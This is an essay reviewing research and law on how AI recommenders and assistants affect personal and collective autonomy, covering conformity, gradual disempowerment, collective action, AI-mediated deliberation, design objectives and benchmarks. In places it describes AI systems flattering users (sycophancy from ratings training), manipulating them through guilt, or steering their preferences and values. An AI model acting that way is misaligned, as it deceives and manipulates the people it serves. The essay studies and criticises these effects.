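A recommender can make people more alike even if nobody intends it to. King (2019), in *Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition*, starts from the fact that people's aims are often vague. Someone who wants to be outdoors on a sunny Saturday may accept a friend's invitation to go water skiing, but would have been just as happy to go hiking. If a recommender had made the suggestion, it would record a correct prediction, even though the suggestion was more specific than what the person wanted. The person's acceptance would not reveal the error.

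Many recommenders make these guesses from the choices of similar people, and King writes that "a prediction of conformity becomes a promotion of conformity". Suppose 100 people want to be outdoors and don't mind how. About half would hike and half would swim if left alone. The recommender's data includes slightly more hikers than swimmers among similar users, so it suggests hiking to all 100, and they all accept. Its records now show a strong taste for hiking that these people never had, and it will base its next suggestions on them.

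King thinks each suggestion takes away very little of a person's authority over their own aims, because it fits something they already wanted. The sum of individual losses would therefore be small even if the whole town took up hiking. Conformity alone need not be a collective loss either, since anyone who misses swimming can go next week. But the town would lose some control if the pool closed for lack of customers before people realised why they had stopped going.

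King describes the argument as "something like a proof of concept" and does not measure the effect. The argument also assumes a simple system that offers one default at a time. King notes that a list of options would reflect a vague aim better, and the simulations by Jiang and colleagues suggest that occasional random recommendations would slow the narrowing.

### When institutions stop needing people

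The most far-reaching argument is in Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They claim that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think that the systems serve human interests largely because they depend on human work and thought, and that AI could end this dependence:

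- **The economy.** In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and their wants would have less effect on what firms produced.
- **Culture.** Harmful ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out. AI systems could create and spread ideas without this limit.
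- **The state.** Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Some states that live on oil revenue are already less responsive to their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might be too.

Competition would drive the change, because firms and states that kept people in charge would lose to those that did not. Attempts to fix one system could also weaken another. For example, a government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer depended on them.

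Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may live well but no longer direct events. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. A society could therefore be rich and hold regular elections but still have lost collective autonomy if its politicians relied on AI to propose, draft and explain laws.

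Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People respond to what they think is happening, and their response can change the result. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and widespread fear of disempowerment could produce a movement that prevents it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through.

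Jedlička is right that organised conflict could change the course of events, and that a forecast which ignores it is incomplete. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work because somebody needs the workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Opposition is therefore likely to be strongest while institutions still depend on people, and much less certain to succeed later.

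### Churches, schools and broadcasters

Older institutions also shaped what whole populations did, often more forcefully than a recommender does. Established churches punished dissent, and schools taught millions of children the same history. Many of these societies would not have been autonomous by Castoriadis's standard, since people believed that their laws came from God. AI should therefore be compared with these institutions rather than with an imagined past in which groups designed their own customs. A village that took its rules from a chatbot instead of a priest might even gain some autonomy, if the villagers found the company behind the chatbot easier to question than God.

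This is a good reply to King, whose mechanism is gentle compared with compulsory schooling. It is weaker against Koralus, because an assistant's private suggestions don't give people the chance to complain about them together, as a congregation can after hearing the same sermon.

Churches needed priests and schools needed teachers, who could refuse an instruction or quietly ignore it. The printing press changed how culture spread, but people still had to write, read and pass on the books. The comparison therefore does not answer Kulveit and colleagues' claim of gradual disempowerment unless someone can show that AI will also leave people indispensable.

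### Leaving the system or changing it together

People can stop using a system they dislike, but doing so may not change a shared practice. If only one writer gives up the assistant, that writer loses 1.97 and the others' work remains just as similar. If 67 of the 100 writers stopped together, each of them would get −0.99, slightly better than the −1 they get when everyone uses it. The 33 who continued would each get 1.01, so everyone who had stopped would be tempted to start again.

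Users may have more influence if they stay and coordinate what they do. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, model a group whose members change their own data to alter what a platform's algorithm learns. If a share α of the population takes part, the platform learns from a mixture:

P = α × P* + (1 − α) × P₀

Here P₀ is the usual pattern of data and P* is the pattern in the members' data after they change it. Hardt and colleagues conclude that even a very small group can have considerable control over the algorithm. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where some of this research took place, reports that experiments on freelancers' CVs supported the theory and that success rose rapidly as more people took part.

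Music fans could use this method to promote an artist. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) used a major streaming platform's publicly released recommender model to test what would happen if fans added one song to playlists they controlled. Fans who controlled fewer than 100 in every million playlists in the training data could increase recommendations of the song by up to 25 times.

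Organising such action among real users is harder. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that changing a single playlist has little effect, and leaves an app for coordinating fans to future work. Groups with different aims can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that nearly always succeeded alone could fall to about 25 per cent effectiveness when another acted at the same time. It also cites Elinor Ostrom's finding that a group's size and the similarity of its members affect whether it can overcome the usual obstacles to cooperation. A hundred writers with an association might manage to cooperate, but millions of strangers who share an assistant probably would not.

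Collective action is only a partial answer to Koralus, because users can push back against a central system only if they know how it is steering them, and private nudges make that hard to see. It is a better answer to King, because people who deliberately made more varied choices would supply the error signal that ordinary acceptance leaves out. It helps against the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe only as long as platforms need people's data. And although the fans govern themselves, they also change what other listeners hear without asking them.

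### AI that helps people agree

AI could also help groups make decisions together. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group, usually of five, writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes to select the leading statements. The members then rank those statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes revised versions for them to rank.

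The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups, the system competed with a human mediator, who was a trained participant rather than a professional. People preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. In three later sets of groups, the majority's lead over the minority on an issue grew by about eight percentage points on average, so the groups became less divided. In one set, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 per cent to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not increase when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

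Minorities made up 29 per cent of groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones, so the system did not simply favour the majority. Still, people moved towards the majority position more often than away from it. The AI may not have been essential, since an exploratory analysis found similar agreement in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

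Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. This assembly had no expert witnesses, and the system does not check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

A group can reach more agreement without gaining autonomy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) go further in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, arguing that a group has no single will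 for a procedure to discover, because every procedure affects what it finds. They would use AI summaries to help people think about where they stand, not to make binding decisions.

Later work has tried to involve more people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers whether AI could ease the conflict between including everyone, treating them equally and giving them time to think. It warns that a model may predict preferences less accurately for people who do not write in standard English, which would give them less influence over the result. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit, because people still have to read, write and come back. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save time, but the representatives could agree on something that the people they represent had never considered. On Castoriadis's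 account, those people would have less reason to see the result as their own.

This kind of mediator is a useful reply to Koralus, because it gives people a shared text to criticise. It could also help the 100 writers agree on a rule about their assistant. But researchers chose the questions in these experiments, whereas the writers would first have to notice for themselves that their work was becoming more alike. They would also need a way to enforce the rule, since each of them would still gain 1.97 by breaking it. Enforcement is harder in the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues, where citizens might agree on what they want from their government but it no longer needs their cooperation.

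## Can AI systems be designed and regulated to protect autonomy?

Design and law can protect parts of autonomy, but nobody has found a single goal for an AI system that protects all of it. The first difficulty is that people change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and help her order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but agreeing would make her earlier instruction useless. The assistant needs some rule about which of her preferences count.

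### Eight goals and how each can fail

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules using their model of users whose preferences can change. The table describes each rule and a case in which it goes wrong. Most of the cases involve Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, or Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

| What the system aims for | A case in which it fails |
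|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the user's preferences at that moment | It converts Bob, because he will enjoy conspiracy theories afterwards. |
| Satisfaction by the preferences the user ends up with | It converts Bob even if it has only one step, because the original Bob's view never counts. |
| Satisfaction by the preferences the user started with | If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist at the start, it keeps him one. |
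| Satisfaction by the preferences the user would have had without the system | Derek would still have longed to be a poet, so it pushes him into a life he hates. |
| Satisfaction at each moment, as long as preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system | It cannot help a tired person become energetic, even if they would be glad of the change. |
| Satisfaction with the next response only | It chooses clickbait. |
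| Satisfaction by one set of preferences that somebody has judged to be correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and choosing Derek's ambition makes him miserable. |
| A result at least as good as doing nothing, by every set of preferences the user might come to have | It does nothing for Bob or for the tired person. |

The last rule, the researchers' attempt at a safe one, gives every possible version of the user a veto. The original Bob would veto any plan that includes a conspiracy theory, even if a converted Bob would enjoy it. This is the right result for Bob. But the rule also forbids a personal trainer from encouraging the tired person to exercise, because that case has the same structure.

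The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings comes closest to the rule that counts only the user's final preferences. People rate an answer after reading it, so training rewards whatever has won their approval by then, including flattery. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain sycophancy.

These examples prove that each rule can fail, though they don't show that it often does. A rule based only on the next response may be adequate for a search engine but poor for a tutor. Still, more data would not remove the problem, because the researchers assumed that the system already knew all of a person's possible preferences and how they change. They find it somewhat reassuring that people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose wishes change. The practical proposals are similarly modest, and each protects some part of autonomy.

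### Asking people what they want to want

Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders learn users' meta-preferences. A platform would then try to tell guilty pleasures from tastes people are glad to have. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it had inferred that someone loved 1970s musicals, that person could confirm this or tell the system to treat the times they watched them as an anomaly.

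They also suggest asking people for consent before a recommendation changes what they want. Film ratings are a rough precedent, since they warn viewers about a film's content beforehand. Asking for consent fits Christman's theory, in which autonomy depends on whether people would accept how their preferences developed, while learning meta-preferences fits Frankfurt's.

Ashton and Franklin did not test the proposal, and they acknowledge the danger that a system could change the meta-preference first. A platform would also have to predict the effect of a recommendation before it could ask for consent. One more fitness video would hardly have changed Leo, so he would have learned almost nothing from an honest warning about each video. A warning about the next thousand would have been more useful, but much harder to get right. Leo's answer could also depend on when the platform asked, since he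 might welcome more fitness videos at midnight, when he is low, and regret them at breakfast.

### Limiting how far a system may change someone

*Constructive Alignment* proposes that a system should try to improve people's well-being within five limits on its influence:

- **Inner coherence.** The system should not set a person's urges, goals and values against one another beyond a tolerable amount.
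- **Reflective endorsement.** People should not look back and wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence.** Preferences should not move too far from where they would have been under some chosen baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system should not make people's factual errors worse where those errors affect what they want.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

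Together these address the main concerns of most theories of personal autonomy. Coherence and endorsement are close to Frankfurt's concerns, and bounded influence is close to those of historical theories. Epistemic integrity helps people respond to good reasons, and empowerment supports Raz's condition that people have an adequate range of options.

The limit on influence is the easiest to put into numbers. If Δ(t) is the distance at step t between a person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, the total must stay within a budget B:

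Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

A separate limit applies to the distance at any single step. Suppose Leo's interest in fitness would have stayed at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but his feed raises it to 0.3, 0.4 and then 0.5 over three months. The distances from 0.2 are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6 and exceed a budget of 0.5. If his interest had instead risen to 0.3 and stayed there, the total would also have reached 0.6 after six months. A small change that lasts can therefore use up the budget, even if the person welcomes it.

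The other limits also depend on one another. If Bob were thoroughly converted, he would look back on the change with approval, so reflective endorsement alone would not protect him. Bounded influence might protect him, but only if the influence is measured against a suitable baseline. The paper suggests that the baseline for an educational system could be a human tutor. It acknowledges that how people would have developed without any intervention is a poor baseline if they were already suffering from addiction or discrimination.

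The proposal is theoretical and does not specify how to measure preferences, what baseline to use or how strict each limit should be. The system's behavior would depend largely on these choices, so a company could adopt all five limits but set them so loosely that nothing changed.

### Keeping up with a changing society

A system can also interfere with autonomy by holding people to their old values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, studied this risk in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* by simulating 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. They represented each person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space. At each step, people's values moved towards those of their neighbours and towards whatever values suited current conditions, while each assistant pulled its user's values back towards a picture of them it had built up from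 the past.

If conditions change at a steady speed v, and neighbours have no influence, a person's values end up behind by this distance:

lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the person, and w is how quickly the person learns from current conditions. With the researchers' usual settings (v = 0.002, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 0.08. It would be 0.04 if the assistant had no pull (α = 0), and 0.24 if α were 0.5. If α stayed at 0.1 but the assistant updated its picture five times as fast, the lag would fall to 0.048.

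The lag was worse after a sudden change in conditions. People whose assistants influenced them weakly soon adapted, while those whose assistants influenced them strongly continued to lag behind. They also kept using their assistants, because the two still agreed with each other. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They propose an assistant that reduces its influence when its user has fallen behind, and updates its model of the user faster.

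Assistants hold people back in this model partly because the researchers assumed that assistants pull people only towards their past. A more serious problem is that the remedy needs a measure of which values suit current conditions. The system would not distinguish someone who rejects a bad but popular norm from someone who has failed to keep up. The assistant would then reinforce the dissenter's old convictions less, leaving them more exposed to social pressure. The researchers acknowledge that resisting social change may sometimes be a moral duty, but their measure of success does not reward it.

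This is one of the few proposals that consider groups. In one version of the model, two communities do best with opposite values, at +1 and −1. As social influence becomes very strong, both move towards the average of 0, which suits neither. Assistants don't contribute to that result because they have caught up with their users by then. But when every assistant had some values chosen by its developer, communities became more alike even without strong social influence. If institutions also adapt to what people value, assistants that slow changes in people's values also slow changes in institutions. That would weaken a society's ability to revise its own practices, which is what Castoriadis meant by autonomy. None of these simulations used data from real people.

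### Keeping people's options open

Another approach avoids guessing what people want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed rewarding an assistant for increasing a person's "empowerment", which measures how much that person's actions affect what happens next. In the version that later researchers use, empowerment is the amount of information that a person's actions carry about later states of the world:

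E = I(actions; later states)

Suppose someone picks one of four buttons at random. If each button opens a different door, the choice determines which of four doors opens, so E is 2 bits. If two buttons open one door and the other two open another, E is 1 bit. If all four open the same door, E is 0, because the choice doesn't affect which door opens.

This objective fits Raz's theory better than the others, but it counts options regardless of their value, so four flavours of crisps would score as highly as four careers. It could also work against people who want fewer options. For example, an assistant trained purely to keep options open would have an incentive to discourage someone from setting a binding limit on their own screen time.

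In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a programming assistant. They wanted it to write the routine parts of a program and stop when the programmer had a real choice to make. To find those points, they had a language model estimate how predictable each continuation was in programs people had written. They then trained the assistant on the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.68 and 0.21. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would learn to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

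In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31 per cent more often and later deleted less of what they had accepted. This is encouraging evidence that an assistant can be more useful by making fewer suggestions, though the study was small and did not test whether people understood or endorsed the resulting program.

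The method also rests on the assumption that a choice matters when it is hard for a model to predict. The trial with the invented farms suggests that predictable choices can matter too. The agent's choices of method were highly predictable even without instructions to take sides, yet a competent analyst could have chosen differently. An assistant trained to stop only at unpredictable points might make such choices without stopping.

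Keeping one person's options open can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange its own work. The researchers tested this in a simple simulated grid containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment without considering the bystander's. In 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant that was not trying to help the user.

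More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the rate of harm depended heavily on the assistant's goal. Yang and colleagues kept the bystander's behaviour fixed, whereas a real coworker might complain or start booking rooms earlier. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that giving each person a loyal assistant would protect collective autonomy.

### Testing how assistants treat their users

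Researchers can also test whether existing assistants support people's control over their lives. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours, using 500 simulated requests per behaviour. Another model scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for specific faults.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out something crucial | 24.2% |
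| Avoiding value manipulation | Wants to honour an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, at some ordinary cost | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% |
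| Maintaining social boundaries | Asks the model to be, say, a romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values. The company's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent on social boundaries, but its later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 per cent, so newer models do not necessarily support users better.

Whether these behaviours protect autonomy is open to dispute. The case is fairly clear when a user asks for guidance without an answer, since a model that gives the answer ignores the request. The test about important decisions is less clear, because a person may have good reasons to want a firm recommendation, and delegating a decision can be an exercise of autonomy. The 468 people who rated a sample of the replies also disagreed with one another. The scoring model's ratings agreed with their average more closely than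 individual raters agreed with the average of the others (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to train models to maximise these scores. Such a model might ask needless questions or refuse to give useful advice.

Newer models show similar weaknesses. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. Each model had conversations of up to six turns with simulated teenagers and adults. On measures of agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviour in 56.0 per cent of conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 43.9 per cent. In one case, a user was weighing up two jobs and the model began with a recommendation. The results for learning were worse, at 45.9 and 16.3 per cent respectively. The models supported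 independent reasoning less often with teenagers than with adults.

These rates would probably be better in ordinary use, because the simulated users had instructions to persist and change tactics when a model resisted. The scoring is also imperfect. The judging model assessed 240 conversations three times each and gave the same verdict every time for 82.5 per cent of them. A majority of outside experts agreed with its verdict in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed.

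Both benchmarks test what a model does in a conversation, not what happens to the person afterwards. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes testing more directly whether people become more or less able to act on their own after repeated help. Warning signs would include fewer attempts to do things alone and more distress when the assistant is unavailable. The Turkish experiment on maths practice used a similar test, an exam that students took without AI. Such a benchmark would take months and need real users, so companies are unlikely to run it before every release.

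### What developers ask of their models

Some developers publish rules on how their models should treat users. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It also asks Claude not to encourage reliance on itself unless the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it. This standard is close to Frankfurt's and Christman's, and it allows delegation that would fail a blunt test of independence.

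OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells them not to pursue their own agenda by steering users. In October 2025 the company added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, which discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

Anthropic also considers groups in its constitution, reasoning that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Koralus raises the same concern about a common source. However, no one can tell from an instruction given to each copy of a model whether millions of conversations are having a common effect.

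Such documents give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. They are weak evidence of how models behave, because the company writes the rules, chooses the training rewards, and can revise both. If users give higher ratings to replies that flatter them or take over their decisions, as Sharma and colleagues found, a company may have to accept lower ratings to follow its own rules.

### What the law requires

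Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban on manipulation applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

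These conditions probably exclude much of what worries philosophers. The companion app that made Tomas feel guilty about leaving may have manipulated him, but a regulator could struggle to show that another month's subscription was significant harm. The ban is even less likely to cover Leo's feed, because ranking videos by how long people watch them is an ordinary business practice. The ban is better suited to an adviser that secretly steers people towards ruinous investments.

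The EU's Digital Services Act instead gives people a choice. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, for example by making a subscription hard to cancel. The UK's Online Safety Act also requires some platforms to let users filter out certain kinds of content.

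American states have concentrated on children and companion chatbots. A 2024 California law restricts "addictive feeds", which rank posts using data about the user, for children whose parents have not consented. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of it. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. A California law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires similar reminders, along with suggestions to take a break, for users the company knows are children.

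In *Beyond possessive agency*, Mbioh (2025) argues that European and British laws mistakenly treat agency as something people carry inside them and can use to protect themselves, for example by withdrawing consent or changing a setting. Special rules for children reinforce this view, because they imply that everyone else can cope. Mbioh thinks that on a modern feed, the user and the system produce the user's choices together, so the law should regulate the relationship between them.

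Mbioh correctly argues that a right to opt out does little for someone whose feed has already shaped their view of whether to opt out. But he supports this by claiming that the gap between what platforms predict and what users do is now negligible. Accurate prediction does not prove that platforms control users, since a friend may know what someone will order for dinner without influencing the choice. Experiments on real feeds do not show such control either, since they found modest effects on political attitudes and often none.

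### Do choice and disclosure help?

The evidence on choice is mixed. About a quarter of participants in the 2023 experiment on X had already chosen its chronological feed. For others, that option may come too late, because switching the algorithm off did not undo its apparent effect on political attitudes. Choice seems more promising when people can commit themselves in advance, as with the binding limits on screen time, but Article 38 does not require platforms to offer such commitments.

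Disclosure often protects people less than lawmakers hope. In an experiment with about 1,600 Americans, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found in 2025 that labelling policy messages as written by AI did not make them significantly less persuasive. Warning people that a writing assistant was biased did not stop it from shifting their attitudes either. Tomas already knows that his companion app is not human, so a reminder would be less useful to him than learning how the company chose the app's farewell message.

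Almost all these rules protect people as individuals. The main exception is Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, including the risks their recommender systems create for public debate and elections. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data to study those risks. This access could help a group notice that its practices are changing, which it must do before it can contest the changes. AI-assisted deliberation might then help its members decide what to do.

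Individual rights are not enough, as shown by the example of the 100 writers whose shared assistant makes their work more alike. Each writer could already stop using it, but would be worse off for doing so alone. They already know the text came from AI, so a notice saying so would not inform them. They would need figures on how similar their work had become, which perhaps only the supplier could produce. They would also need a way to bargain collectively with the supplier over what the assistant suggests.
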